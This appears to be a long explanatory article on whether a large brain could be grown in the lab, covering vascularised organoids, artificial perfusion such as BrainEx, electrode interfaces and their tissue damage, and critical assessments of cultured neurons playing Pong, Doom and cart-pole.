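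A team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) reported the most convincing version so far in January 2026. *Scalable high-fidelity human vascularized cortical assembloids recapitulate neurovascular co-development and cell specialization* (Bhalla, Gulsuyu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team fused vessel organoids with cortical ones and found hollow vessels with some features of both arteries and veins. The tissue had less oxygen shortage, fewer dying cells and better-connected neurons than cortical organoids without vessels. According to The Week's *Growing a brain in the lab*, the team placed a vessel organoid at each end of the cortical one, and vessels spread evenly through the tissue within weeks. The Yale group and Sun's group had both reported open tubes before this, although The Week's article says earlier attempts had failed to produce them. The even spread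 and the close resemblance to foetal vessels look like the more important advances.

Stanford's work on organoids with blood vessels, which attracted a lot of attention in 2025, used heart and liver tissue, not brain tissue. The team tried 34 chemical recipes and found one that produced heart organoids with branching vessels, then adapted the approach to liver (Bai, 2025, Stanford Medicine). The researchers hope to extend it to other organs. Brain tissue may be harder because heart muscle and blood vessels come from the same layer of the embryo, while brain tissue comes from another.

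### Getting vessels to carry flow

A vessel feeds tissue properly only if liquid flows through it, bringing oxygen and removing waste. Having the right cells and a hollow shape is not enough. The UCSF vessels were hollow, but nothing flowed through them in the dish. Madeline Lancaster, who developed the first brain organoids, called the result a "major step" but said that truly functional vessels were still a long way off.

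Some groups have tested organoid vessels by pushing liquid through them. Sun and colleagues injected fluid into their vessel organoids, and it moved along the tubes and stretched the walls without leaking. They did this before fusing the vessels with brain tissue, and they listed blood flow as something still to add. *Human in vitro models of neurovasculature* describes a test in which researchers held the Yale organoids between two filters and pumped a tracer through them. Both tests showed that the tubes were open, but neither showed that a pumped supply could keep the tissue alive for months.

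The organoids with vessels may have survived so much better because liquid seeped in through the open tubes, or because endothelial cells release chemicals that protect nearby cells. The Galway study used two stem-cell lines. Cell death fell in the treated organoids from both lines, but a fluorescent tracer entered treated organoids more easily than untreated ones in only one line. This suggests that easier entry of liquid was not the only cause. The researchers described their network as open and leaky, and said they would need a system with moving fluid to find out whether it worked as a circulation. If much of the benefit is chemical, it might not carry over to thicker tissue, where cells would still run out of oxygen despite the protection.

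According to *Disease modelling with in vitro vascularised organoids*, flow also helps the vessels themselves to mature by dragging on their walls, a force called shear stress. *Vascularised Brain Organoids* adds that shear stress helps them form the blood–brain barrier, the tight seal that keeps many substances in the blood out of the brain. But a dish can't supply flow until the vessels have developed enough to hold it, and they need flow to develop.

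Microfluidic chips, which contain channels a fraction of a millimetre wide, are one way to get vessels into an organoid. A pump drives liquid along the channels, and vessel cells sprout from the channels towards the organoid. Salmon and colleagues used such a chip to grow a vessel network that could carry flow, but the network reached only about 0.04 mm into the organoid. That is less than a seventh of the distance oxygen can diffuse in a small ball of adult-like tissue.

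Printing puts the channels inside the tissue from the start. Skylar-Scott and colleagues (2019) at Harvard packed hundreds of thousands of small cell clusters into a dense paste, printed lines of gelatin through it and melted the gelatin away to leave channels. Pumping liquid through the channels kept the thick tissue alive, while the core of tissue without channels began to die within 12 hours. However, their main demonstration used heart cells and lasted only days.

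Printed channels also have to be very close together. If they are 0.1 mm wide and the liquid in them stays saturated with air, tissue that uses oxygen as fast as an adult brain would need a channel roughly every 0.4 mm. That is about 9 km of channel per litre of tissue, and all of it has to stay open while the tissue around it grows and moves.

These remedies can be combined, with printed channels as the main supply and sprouting vessels filling the space between them. But *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which covers literature found in searches up to June 2026, still lists incomplete flow through vessels among the field's main limitations. The most reliable way to get blood through an organoid is still to transplant it into an animal, whose vessels grow into it.

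### What a litre of tissue would need

A free-standing brain would have no host to supply blood vessels, so it would need its own network that branches as a natural one does. In a person, a few large arteries divide repeatedly into capillaries less than a hundredth of a millimetre wide, which join into veins. Organoids mostly lack the large vessels that a pump would need to attach to.

The network would also have to work from early on, because a builder can't grow a litre of tissue first and add the blood supply later. An embryo's heart starts beating about three weeks after conception, when the embryo is a few millimetres long. A grown brain would need a pump by the time it reached about that size, and the connection between them would have to keep up as the tissue's volume increased many thousandfold.

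A large grown brain would need blood or a substitute that carries oxygen in a similar way. Adult-like tissue with the mass of a human brain would use about 50 ml of oxygen a minute. Culture medium in contact with air holds only about 4.5 ml of oxygen per litre, so at least 11 litres would have to flow through the tissue every minute, even if the tissue extracted all the oxygen. Blood carries about 200 ml per litre, nearly all of it attached to haemoglobin, so a real brain needs only about three-quarters of a litre a minute.

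A grown brain would also need an artificial lung to add oxygen to its blood and remove carbon dioxide. Hospitals already use machines that combine an artificial lung with a pump to support patients whose heart or lungs have failed, usually for days or weeks. Blood tends to clot when it touches plastic tubing, and drugs that prevent clotting make bleeding more likely. Either problem would be serious in a grown brain. A clot, for example, would kill the tissue it cut off from the blood supply, as in a stroke.

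A dialysis filter can remove many of the other small waste molecules, but a body also has a liver to break down toxins and glands to supply hormones, including the T3 that van der Kroeg's group had to add by hand. Researchers would have to work out which of these functions brain tissue needs over many years and replace each one. Some of this may be easy, since organoids survive for years in a medium that technicians replace regularly. Those organoids are tiny, though, and a large volume of fresh medium dilutes whatever they release.

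Infection may be the hardest problem to prevent for decades. Microglia can deal with some microbes, but the tissue would lack the rest of an immune system, and bacteria grow well in warm, sugary liquid. A laboratory can discard a contaminated organoid, but not a single large brain. If the risk of a fatal infection were only 1% a month, the chance of avoiding one over the twenty years that a human brain takes to mature would be about 9%. Builders would need a much lower risk, or separate compartments that they could isolate and treat.

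### Keeping a pig's brain going

The best-known evidence that machines can sustain a whole large brain comes from a system called BrainEx. In *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours post-mortem*, Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues (2019) describe experiments at Yale on 32 brains from pigs slaughtered for food. Four hours after death, they connected brains to a machine that pumped a warm, cell-free liquid through the arteries in pulses. The liquid carried oxygen on haemoglobin and contained drugs to protect the cells. The machine refreshed it with an oxygenator and a dialysis filter.

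After six hours of pumping, the brains were in much better condition than brains that weren't pumped. Small vessels widened in response to a drug, immune cells reacted to a substance that triggers inflammation, and the tissue used oxygen and glucose. Individual neurons could still fire in slices later cut from the brains.

The researchers never detected the coordinated electrical activity that goes with awareness or thought, and they had anaesthetics ready in case it appeared. The liquid included a drug that dampens neuronal firing, so it is unclear whether the drug prevented this activity or the brains were too damaged to produce it.

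A later experiment in Texas helps to fill this gap. In 2023, Shariff and colleagues separated the circulation of an anaesthetised pig's brain from that of the rest of its body and used a computer-controlled pump to maintain the brain's blood flow. The brain's electrical activity stayed largely normal for about five hours. The brain was still inside the pig's head, and it had not gone four hours without oxygen beforehand.

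The two experiments make artificial life support for a large brain look much less far-fetched. Pumps, oxygenators and filters can support a pig's brain for a few hours, and no law of nature obviously prevents them from doing so for longer. But in both experiments the pig had already grown a complete network of vessels, from the main arteries down to the capillaries, which nobody can yet make. A free-standing brain would need that network and about twenty years of artificial support, roughly 30,000 times as long as the BrainEx experiment lasted.

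## Reading from and writing to neurons

A brain in a tank would have no eyes, ears or muscles, so electronics would have to supply its input and collect its output. Researchers already do this with small pieces of grown tissue, usually through an electrode array, a grid of tiny metal contacts that records from neurons and stimulates them.

### Detecting and triggering a spike

The inside of a resting neuron is about 70 millivolts negative compared with the fluid around it. When the neuron fires, positive ions rush in through its membrane and briefly change the voltage in the nearby fluid. An electrode close enough picks up this change. *Bridging the Gap* (Wu, Gong and Liu, 2026) puts its size at several to 500 millionths of a volt. Amplifiers and filters then separate the signal from background noise.

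A neuron's electrical signal fades quickly with distance. *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons* (Kaszás, Meszéna and colleagues, 2025) reports that electrodes have detected spikes from more than 0.1 mm away, but that researchers in one careful study could tell neighbouring neurons apart only within 0.03 mm. Software separates the neurons by comparing the size and shape of their spikes, which differ slightly from neuron to neuron. In theory one electrode might follow about 100 neurons, but in recent experiments each electrode has usually followed three at most.

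To trigger a spike, the electrode delivers a brief negative pulse. This makes the fluid just outside a nearby cell more negative, which reduces the voltage difference across the membrane. If the difference falls far enough, channels in the membrane open, ions rush in and the neuron fires. The pulse affects whatever is close by, including the axons of distant cells, and Smirnova and colleagues say the number of neurons that respond is largely unknown. Experimenters therefore tend to know more about which neurons they are recording than about which they are stimulating.

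### Encoding and decoding

Experimenters also have to decide what the pulses and spikes represent. Encoding turns the state of a task into a pattern of stimulation, and decoding turns the neurons' spikes into an action. In an experiment with the video game Pong, for example, the position of the ball determined which electrodes stimulated a flat culture of neurons. Software then compared the activity in regions chosen beforehand and moved the paddle accordingly.

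Some decoders also learn. *Organoid Array Computing*, by Leung, Loewith and Frisch, describes a speech test in which researchers converted 240 recordings of Japanese vowels into electrical pulses, sent them to an organoid, and used AI to interpret the response. An organoid used this way is called a reservoir. It turns each pattern of stimulation into a more complex pattern of activity, which software can then classify, as *Beyond Silicon* (2026) explains.

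To judge whether tissue has learned anything, it matters whether the decoder was trained too. If the decoding rule stays fixed, as in Pong, a better score can't come from the decoder, but if it is trained along with the tissue, some or all of the improvement may come from the software.

A poor code could also make capable tissue look useless. Talavera and Ulmann note that nobody has a general, reliable method for getting information into and out of organoids. A natural brain doesn't have this problem in the same way, because the eye and the visual cortex develop together. Tissue that developed with one consistent code might adapt to it, so the builder's initial choice of code would matter less, but this is a guess.

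### How much of an organoid the electrodes reach

Most laboratories rest the tissue on a flat array. Kim and Ryu (2026), in *Recent Advances in Microelectrode Array Interfaces for Organoids*, say that these arrays typically have fewer than 100 electrodes per square millimetre and record only from the tissue's underside. One high-density chip has 26,400 electrodes spaced 0.0175 mm apart, but it can record from only 1,024 at a time. Researchers who placed 14 organoid slices on this chip detected bursts of activity across the network in 12 of them. Slicing brings inner cells within reach of the electrodes, but it also cuts axons.

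Other designs bring the electrodes to the tissue. A mesh hangs in the liquid, and the organoid grows around it. A "kirigami" device, named after the Japanese art of paper cutting, stretches into a basket under the organoid's weight. A shell folds up around the organoid. Smirnova and colleagues centre their plan for organoid intelligence on this last kind of interface. The shell Kim and Ryu describe has only three electrodes, but it detected 7,785 spikes, compared with 2,025 for flat electrodes.

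The largest recent advance in coverage is a porous framework from a team that included Northwestern University and City University of Hong Kong. It wraps 91% of a millimetre-scale organoid with 240 electrodes, according to City University of Hong Kong's *Full-coverage 3D Neural Interface Unlocks Whole-organoid Mapping of Human Brain Activity* (2026). For larger organoids, *360° size-adjustable microelectrode array system for electrophysiological monitoring of cerebral organoids* (Ozaki, Ohta and colleagues, 2025) describes 64 electrodes on eight movable probes that fit tissue up to 3.7 mm wide.

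All these wraparound devices record mainly from the outside, while penetrating probes go deeper. Smirnova and colleagues calculated the effect of inserting a Neuropixels 2.0 probe, which has four thin silicon needles, into an organoid 1 mm wide. About 500 of its electrodes would touch the tissue, and it could record from 384 at once. It would displace about 1.5% of the organoid and be close enough to detect about 14% of the cells. It would actually pick up far fewer neurons, because most are silent most of the time. Smirnova and colleagues say that even the best probes record fewer than 1% of the neurons within range.

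| Interface | Channels | Reach into the tissue | Longest use reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flat array | under 100 per mm² | underside only | about 100 days on the company FinalSpark's platform |
| High-density chip | 26,400 electrodes, 1,024 at once | surface of a slice | – |
| Mesh | 61 | tissue close to the mesh, inside the organoid | 1 year |
| Folding shell | 3 | outside of a 0.4–0.6 mm organoid | – |
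| Kirigami basket | 32 | outside of the organoid | 179 days |
| Porous framework, 2026 | 240 | 91% of the outside | – |
| Neuropixels 2.0 | 384 at once | right through a 1 mm organoid | 150 days or more, in rats and mice |
| Utah array (rigid needles) | usually 96 or 128 | about 1.5 mm | over 5 years, in people |

Researchers can reach many more cells with light, by adding genes that make neurons glow when they are active or fire when light hits them. Smirnova and colleagues say that microscopes can image individual cells in a volume hundreds of micrometres wide about a thousand times a second, although stimulating cells one by one is much slower. In mice, current methods can monitor about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025). But recordings on that scale sample each neuron too rarely to catch every spike. Tissue also scatters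 light, which limits how deep these methods can reach, and Kim and Ryu warn that repeated exposure can damage cells, so light is better suited to short experiments than to running a machine for years.

### How many channels a large brain would need

The new porous framework has 240 electrodes. If the organoid inside it has 100,000 cells, the figure Talavera and Ulmann give for current organoids, that is about one electrode for every 420 cells. By their figures, a human brain has about a million times as many cells, so keeping the same ratio would take about 240 million electrodes.

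Covering the surface of a large brain with electrodes would give access to only a small part of it. A ball of tissue with the volume of a human brain would be about 137 mm wide. With electrodes spaced as they are on a 1 mm organoid, its surface would hold about 4.5 million, or one for every 22,000 cells. Most of the tissue would also be out of the electrodes' range. About half the tissue in a 1 mm ball is within 0.1 mm of the surface, compared with less than 0.5% in the large ball.

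Such a brain wouldn't necessarily be cut off from the world, because a person's brain also has few connections to the outside for its size. By the usual textbook figures, each optic nerve has about a million fibres and each hearing nerve about 30,000. The two optic nerves therefore supply roughly one fibre for every 43,000 neurons in the brain, which is fewer connections per neuron than the wrapped ball has. Artificial senses work with even fewer connections. Smirnova and colleagues point out that one bionic eye used 24 electrodes and that current cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve, use between 10 and 22.

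Those implants have an advantage, though, because they send signals to a brain that already has pathways for sight or sound. Nerve fibres also end on particular cells in an orderly arrangement, whereas an electrode stimulates whatever is near it. A few million inputs might therefore be enough for a grown brain if they are well placed, but might not be if they are electrodes scattered over its surface.

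The ratio matters much more if wires have to replace connections inside the brain. If a brain were made of 12 million separate balls, every signal between balls would have to pass through electronics. Even ten electrodes per ball would mean 120 million electrodes. Benson-Tilsen thinks linking distant parts of a living brain would take more than a million connections to have a major effect on problem-solving, while current implants provide fewer than 10,000.

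### The butcher number

Pushing electrodes into tissue kills cells. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen calls the number of neurons killed per neuron recorded the "butcher number", and argues that electrodes which kill more neurons than they record can't safely provide millions of connections.

Kaszás and colleagues estimated how many neurons were killed for each one recorded in 28 experiments, mainly from the size of the hole each device makes. The ratio was between about 190 and 290 for the Utah arrays used in many studies of paralysed people. One of these arrays recorded an average of 80 neurons and destroyed an estimated 23,000. Carbon fibres and thin, flexible threads killed far fewer, roughly 1.5 to 8 for each neuron recorded. Recording nearly every neuron in a piece of cortex would require a ratio below 0.05, or fewer than one neuron killed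 for every twenty recorded.

The implant company Neuralink chose the threads. *An integrated brain-machine interface platform with thousands of channels* (Musk, 2019) describes 3,072 electrodes on 96 threads and a surgical robot that can insert 192 electrodes a minute. At that rate, one robot would need about three and a half days to insert a million electrodes. Kaszás and colleagues estimate that a thread array with 3,072 electrodes killed about 11,600 neurons and recorded from about 1,400.

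A later experiment placed 1,024 electrodes in about a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex and distinguished 987 neurons. Kaszás and colleagues consider it the most promising result so far. But inserting the electrodes destroyed at least 4% of the tissue, and they detected only about 5 to 10% of the active neurons.

It is hard to improve much on this by making needles thinner. If each needle had one electrode, recording every neuron in a cubic millimetre while displacing no more than 1% of the tissue would require needles between 0.6 and 3.7 micrometres wide. The thinnest needles that can enter the cortex unsupported are about 5 micrometres wide. A needle's stiffness depends on the fourth power of its width, so shrinking it from 5 micrometres to 0.6 would make it almost 5,000 times less stiff, and it would buckle. Flexible threads avoid buckling because a stiff wire carries them in, but the hole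 must then be wide enough for the wire.

Some newer designs reduce the damage by leaving most of the hardware outside the brain. *A method for efficient, rapid, and minimally invasive implantation* describes chips that sit on a rat's brain, each with a carbon fibre reaching down into the cortex. The paper estimates that burying one chip could displace about 1,100 neurons. A fibre takes up the space of only about three neurons per millimetre of depth. The team successfully implanted 187 of 214 chips, but the chips had no working electronics.

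Thin fibres also seem to do less harm over time. In rats with long-term implants, *Post-explant profiling of subcellular-scale carbon fiber intracortical electrodes and surrounding neurons* found that the density of neurons near the fibres was 18% lower than normal, though the remaining neurons looked stretched.

A free-standing brain could avoid much of this damage, because its tissue can grow around electrodes that are already in place. The mesh with 61 electrodes took up about 0.1% of the volume of a 2 mm organoid, and Kim and Ryu report no structural damage after a year. So the butcher number is a much stronger objection to putting millions of electrodes in a person than to building them into grown tissue. Anyone building a large brain would still have to fit the mesh around the blood vessels and keep it working as the tissue expanded.

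### The chemical signals that electrodes miss

Benson-Tilsen's other objection, which he calls "bad feedback", would apply even if electrodes killed no cells. At a synapse, the receiving cell can release chemicals that make the sending cell transmit more or less strongly, and both cells adjust the connection during learning. Tissue can change how it responds to an electrode's pulses, but it can't make the pulses stronger or weaker unless someone programs the electronics to respond to its activity.

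It is unclear how much this would hold back learning. People with cochlear implants learn to understand speech through electrical stimulation alone, so the missing feedback evidently doesn't prevent all learning. But the implants replace only the first step in hearing, and the synapses beyond it work normally. A machine that used electrodes for millions of its internal connections would lose the feedback at each one.

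Some devices can deliver chemicals as well as electricity. Kim and Ryu describe an array of 18 needles, one of which carries an optical fibre and a channel for drugs. Researchers used it to block synapses in a network of rat neurons by pumping in a drug over four minutes. This is useful for experiments, but a synapse is much faster, releasing its chemicals onto one particular cell within about a thousandth of a second. Laboratories have also built miniature sensors for these chemicals, but according to Kaszás and colleagues, nobody has shown one interacting with synapses in a living animal.

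A more radical approach uses living neurons as the contact. The device contains grown neurons that communicate with its electronics, extend fibres into the brain and form ordinary synapses there. This could help with both objections, since the fibres grow into place and the synapses carry chemical signals in both directions. Science Corp's *biohybrid neural interfaces* traces the idea to a 1996 implant, a small glass cone that encouraged a patient's neurons to grow into it. The cone let a patient control a computer, but results varied between patients. Kaszás and colleagues report that the US regulator eventually withdrew approval for further procedures.

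More recently, researchers placed light-sensitive neurons on the surface of mouse brains, where they survived for several weeks and connected with the brain. The mice learned to perform tasks in response to light shone on the implant, which is good evidence that signals from it reached the brain. Nobody can yet control which cells the new fibres connect to, and Kaszás and colleagues expect that a full understanding of how to do so is probably several decades from practical use. Science Corp is developing a device of this kind for people, but The Next Web (2026) reports that its first human implant will only record and will contain no grown neurons.

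## What cultured neurons have learned to do

By stimulating cultured neurons and recording their activity, researchers have used them to move the paddle in a video game, guide a simulated animal to food and balance a virtual pole. Cultured neurons have also formed part of systems that recognise speech and Braille. These experiments are the main evidence that grown tissue can compute, but only one of the two designs they use requires the neurons to learn.

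### Two ways to compute with neurons

In a closed loop, the neurons' activity changes a real or simulated world, and electrodes feed its new state back to them as stimulation. A culture's first actions have little to do with its input, because nothing has prepared the neurons for the task. The experimenters then stimulate the neurons differently after successes and failures, hoping to change the connections between neurons so that successful actions become more common. If the code stays fixed and the score rises more than in a suitable control, something in the tissue has probably changed.

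In reservoir computing, the method behind the speech test in the previous section, the tissue doesn't have to change. In the simplest version, a digital program called a readout multiplies the number of spikes at each electrode by a weight, adds up the results and uses the totals to choose an answer. Training adjusts the weights until the program gives the right answer as often as possible.

The tissue can still be useful, because it may do things that a weighted sum cannot. A common test of reservoirs is to predict the Hénon map, a short equation whose values look random. Leaving out a small noise term, it works like this:

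next value = 1 − 1.4 × (current value)² + 0.3 × (previous value)

A readout that receives only the current value can't make this prediction, because it can't square a number and has no record of the previous value. A reservoir can approximate both the square and the previous value if its response fades gradually and isn't proportional to its input. The readout then only has to find the right weighted sum of the reservoir's signals.

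Many non-living things also respond in this way. *Versatile and Robust Reservoir Computing with PWM‐Driven Heterogenous R–C Circuits* describes a reservoir of resistors and capacitors that predicts the Hénon map. Training changes only the readout. An organoid reservoir can therefore be highly accurate even if the organoid has not learned or even helped. Researchers can check whether it helped only by training the same kind of readout on the original signal without any tissue.

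### Pong

The idea of giving cultured neurons a body to control is decades old. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* traces it to Steve Potter's group, which connected a culture to a simulated animal. DeMarse and colleagues later had a culture control the pitch and roll of a simulated aircraft. But *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior* (2008) points out that some early simulated animals avoided obstacles or followed objects through fixed responses, without learning.

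The best-known experiment of this kind is DishBrain, the Pong system from the Australian company Cortical Labs. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) grew flat cultures of human or mouse cortical cells on electrode arrays, as they describe in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*. Smithsonian Magazine's *A Clump of Human Brain Cells on a Computer Chip* reports about 800,000 cells, while *Playing Brains*, an article on the ethics of the work, reports about a million.

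Pulses from eight electrodes represented the ball's position. When the paddle hit the ball, the whole array delivered one brief, predictable burst. When it missed, the culture received unpredictable pulses for four seconds, and the ball set off again in a random direction. Kagan and colleagues based this feedback on the free energy principle, a theory that self-organising systems act to reduce surprise. If the theory applies to a dish of neurons, their activity should shift towards patterns that hit the ball, because hitting it avoids the unpredictable pulses.

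Pong has no simple chance level, so the researchers used several controls: an array with liquid but no cells, a culture that moved the paddle without receiving any signals about the ball, a paddle that followed random noise, and cells that were not neurons.

Each session lasted 20 minutes. Both human and mouse cultures had longer rallies on average in the last 15 minutes than in the first five, while the controls did not improve. In the later period, both also had longer average rallies than the no-cell, no-information and random-noise controls. The published test statistics imply an average improvement of about 0.9 standard deviations for the human cultures and 0.6 for the mouse cultures, assuming that each test compared the two periods of the same sessions. These effects are respectable, but they measure how consistently the cultures improved, not how well they played. The cultures played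 poorly enough that the researchers counted any rally of more than three hits as long.

Some details make the result less impressive. The human cultures initially played worse than an array with no cells, so part of their improvement was a recovery from a bad start. On long rallies, they ended significantly ahead of only one of the three main controls. The 239 sessions with neurons came from just 20 cultures. Repeated sessions with one culture are not independent evidence, so the very small p-values probably overstate how certain the result is.

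A follow-up experiment with 486 sessions is more persuasive because it changed only the feedback. One group of cultures received the usual pulses after hits and misses. A second group received no stimulation at those moments, and for a third, the ball bounced back after a miss and the game continued. Only the cultures that received the usual pulses improved during a session, which is good evidence that the feedback mattered and that signals about the ball were not enough by themselves. Over three days of testing, however, the cultures did not improve from one day to the next.

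Materials other than neurons can also improve at Pong. Strong and colleagues (2024) connected a hydrogel, a soft, water-rich polymer, to a simulated version of the game. Electrical stimulation moves ions around in the gel, and their new arrangement records past stimulation. Cosmos' *Jelly plays Pong and gets better at with practice* reports that the gel's ability to hit the ball improved by 10%. This shows that a rising score can come from a very simple physical memory, so the score alone is not enough to show anything like learning in an animal. It doesn't explain DishBrain's improvement, however, because DishBrain's controls without neurons failed to improve.

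### The dispute over "sentience"

The paper's title claimed that the neurons "exhibit sentience", and Kagan and colleagues called the result "synthetic biological intelligence". Most people take sentience to mean the ability to feel, but Kagan and colleagues defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They treated a goal-directed change in activity as intelligence.

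In a 2023 letter to the journal *Neuron*, Fuat Balcı and other neuroscientists argued that simple adaptation in a dish does not justify claims of sentience or intelligence. Kagan and colleagues replied in the same journal that they had stated what they meant by sentience, and that the field needed agreed terms for such systems.

The critics seem to have the stronger argument. Defining a word in the body of a paper helps little when the title uses it without the definition, and this definition is so broad that Strong's hydrogel might meet it. But the dispute is about what to call the result, and it does not affect the reliability of the rally-length measurements. Those measurements give no evidence either way about whether the neurons felt anything.

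### Searching for settings that work

A poor code can hide what neurons can learn, so Cortical Labs and Honda's European research institute tested many codes. In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) describe about 4,000 hours of experiments on 26 cultures using the CL1, a Cortical Labs device that houses neurons on an electrode array.

A simulated animal had to find food in a six-by-six grid. At each step it could move forward, turn left or turn right. A sensor indicated whether the smell of food was strongest to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind, and the culture received this as a low, medium or high rate of pulses in the middle of the array. Software counted spikes in three outer regions, one for each action, and carried out the action whose region was most active compared with its normal level. The culture received structured bursts of stimulation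 after a good step and random pulses after a bad one.

The researchers varied six settings, including pulse strength and width, which gave 1,296 combinations. They tested 64 of these in a second stage with different cultures and kept 12 that consistently beat the controls. All 12 used the strongest current in the search, so, as the researchers acknowledge, there may be better settings outside the range they tried.

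Random choices would be correct a third of the time. In the best 1% of the runs with five short episodes, the cultures chose correctly 39% of the time in the first episode, 33% in the second and 53% in the fifth. In the best 10% of runs, accuracy rose only from 35% to 42%.

These percentages probably overstate how well the cultures learned, because the researchers picked the best runs by their scores in the same experiment. The scores were noisy, so some of those runs were merely lucky. The worst 1% of runs got steadily worse, from 21% to 16%. But luck is unlikely to explain all of the improvement. When the researchers reassigned the three output regions to different actions in the recordings of the best runs, the upward trend disappeared on average. Good settings from the first stage also produced learning in the second stage, which used different cultures.

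Cultures did better with five episodes separated by two-minute rests than with one long episode of the same total length. Zhou and colleagues avoid calling this memory. The rests between trials were also two minutes, so they can't rule out that stimulation from an earlier trial affected a later one. They also did not test whether the improvement outlasted the experiment.

### The comparison with a digital learner

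Zhou and colleagues also gave the food-finding task to a deep Q-network (DQN), a small artificial neural network that learns by trial and error which action should bring the most reward. They gave it the same number of steps as the cultures and tried about 9,500 versions of its settings. The best cultures scored 18% higher than the DQN in one long episode and 25% higher over five short ones. The DQN needed at least four times as many episodes to catch up.

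This is a claim about sample efficiency, or how much a system learns from a given amount of experience. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025) makes a similar comparison for DishBrain and Pong, and reports that the cultures outperformed deep reinforcement learning programs when both had a similarly short time to play.

A DQN is a weak baseline for this task, though, because it is designed for problems with far more possible situations and usually needs a lot of experience. The food-finding task has three sensor readings and three actions, so there are only 27 fixed rules for matching readings to actions. The right rule is obvious: turn towards the smell, or move forward if it is straight ahead. A program that kept a running score for each of the nine reading-action pairs would probably learn this quickly. Zhou and colleagues deliberately left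 out such methods, arguing that they don't capture the complex learning of biological and artificial networks. That is a fair choice for studying how cultures learn, but it means the result doesn't show that neurons learn this task faster than a computer can.

Counting steps also favors the cultures. With the winning settings, each step took 6 to 12 seconds including feedback, so 150 steps took at least 15 minutes. A computer can run thousands of steps of such a simple game per second. Sample efficiency matters most when experience is hard to gather, as it is for a robot that can break, and much less in a simulation.

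The DQN levelled off at about 75% of the maximum score when it had up to 1,000 episodes. The cultures did not seem to have levelled off after five episodes, so it is unclear how well they could eventually do.

### Balancing a pole

A group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, connected an organoid in a closed loop to a virtual task called cart-pole, in which a pole must be kept upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. This is harder than it sounds for a person with a keyboard, because small errors grow quickly. A computer can keep the pole up indefinitely with a short formula that uses the position and speed of the cart and the pole.

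*Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids* (Robbins, Schweiger et al., 2024) describes experiments on 16 organoids grown from mouse stem cells. The researchers first recorded each organoid to locate neurons, then stimulated the neurons one at a time to find which ones made others fire. Using these results, they chose two neurons to receive the angle of the pole and two whose spikes would push the cart. Another 5 to 12 neurons received training pulses.

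Each attempt ended when the pole leaned more than 16 degrees. In two of the three conditions, the neurons received a short burst of training pulses whenever their average performance over the last five attempts was worse than over the last 20. In the adaptive condition, an algorithm chose which pair of neurons to stimulate, favouring pairs whose stimulation had previously been followed by an improvement. In the random condition, the pulses went to five neurons in random order. In the third condition, the neurons received no training pulses.

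The researchers divided the work into 15-minute cycles. A cycle counted as proficient if the best tenth of its attempts lasted at least 20.5 seconds, a threshold based on the top 1% of results from a program that pushed the cart at random.

| Training | Cycles | Proficient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 2.3% |
| Random | 68 | 4.4% |
| Adaptive, alternating with other conditions | 92 | 22.8% |
| Adaptive only | 141 | 45.4% |

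UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) compares 46% proficient cycles under adaptive training with 4.5% under random training. But the 46% comes from experiments that used adaptive training continuously, and the 4.5% from experiments that switched between conditions. The fairer comparison is 22.8% with 4.4%, a roughly fivefold difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The algorithm's choices may not explain the whole difference, because one condition stimulated two neurons and the other five.

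It is also unclear how much of the learning took place in the organoid. The code stayed fixed and the training pulses stopped while the organoid was controlling the pole, so the tissue must have changed in some way that affected its control. But the algorithm was also learning which pulses tended to help. One could describe the set-up as a digital program searching for ways to push the tissue into a useful state. ScienceAlert's *Scientists grew mini brains then trained them to solve an engineering problem* makes the related point that the organoids had no understanding of the task.

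After a 45-minute rest, performance returned to its starting level. David Haussler, one of the researchers, thinks longer-lasting improvement will require more sophisticated organoids, perhaps with several of the brain regions that animals use to learn. That is reasonable, because animals store memories with the help of structures that a cortical organoid lacks, but the group has not yet shown it.

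The paper appeared in *Cell Reports* in 2026. The accompanying data (Robbins, 2025) cover 19 organoids and 432 training cycles, the same number of cycles as in the 2024 version, so the published result appears to come from the same experiment rather than a repeat. The group has since moved on to human tissue. UC Santa Cruz (2026) describes a public demonstration in June in which a volunteer from the audience struggled to match a human organoid that had been practising for about half an hour. This is an encouraging sign that the method works with human cells, but one live session without controls can't show how much of the performance came from training.

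### Doom

Cortical Labs attracted far more attention in February 2026 with a video of about 200,000 human neurons playing Doom, a first-person shooting game from 1993 in which the player explores a three-dimensional world and fights enemies. Sean Cole, an independent developer, set up the game through the company's cloud service, according to 80 Level's *Lab grown human brain cells just learned to play Doom*. Futurism's *This is Your Brain Playing Doom* quotes Kagan as saying Doom was much more complex than Pong, which had taken the company 18 months.

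The cultured neurons played a much simpler version of Doom than a human player, who has to make sense of the picture. TechRadar's *Can it play Doom?* explains that when a monster appears on the left of the screen, electrodes stimulate the left side of the culture's sensory area, and software turns the resulting activity into movements and shots. How hard the task is for the neurons depends on how much of the work the software does in preparing their input and interpreting their output.

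The neurons played clumsily, and their character died often, according to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*. To establish that the neurons learned, one would want to compare their scores over time with those from the same software fed random spikes. A video can't provide that comparison. It is better evidence that an outside developer can now connect living neurons to a complicated game without building a laboratory, which should make proper experiments easier to run.

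### Organoids that help to classify signals

The best-known organoid reservoir is Brainoware, which Hongwei Cai and colleagues built in 2023. In its speech test, it had to tell which of eight speakers was saying Japanese vowels, and guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing* reports an accuracy of 78%, give or take about 5 points, and a score of 0.82 for predicting a chaotic equation, where 1 would be perfect. The readouts were standard statistical methods, logistic regression for speech and linear regression for the equation.

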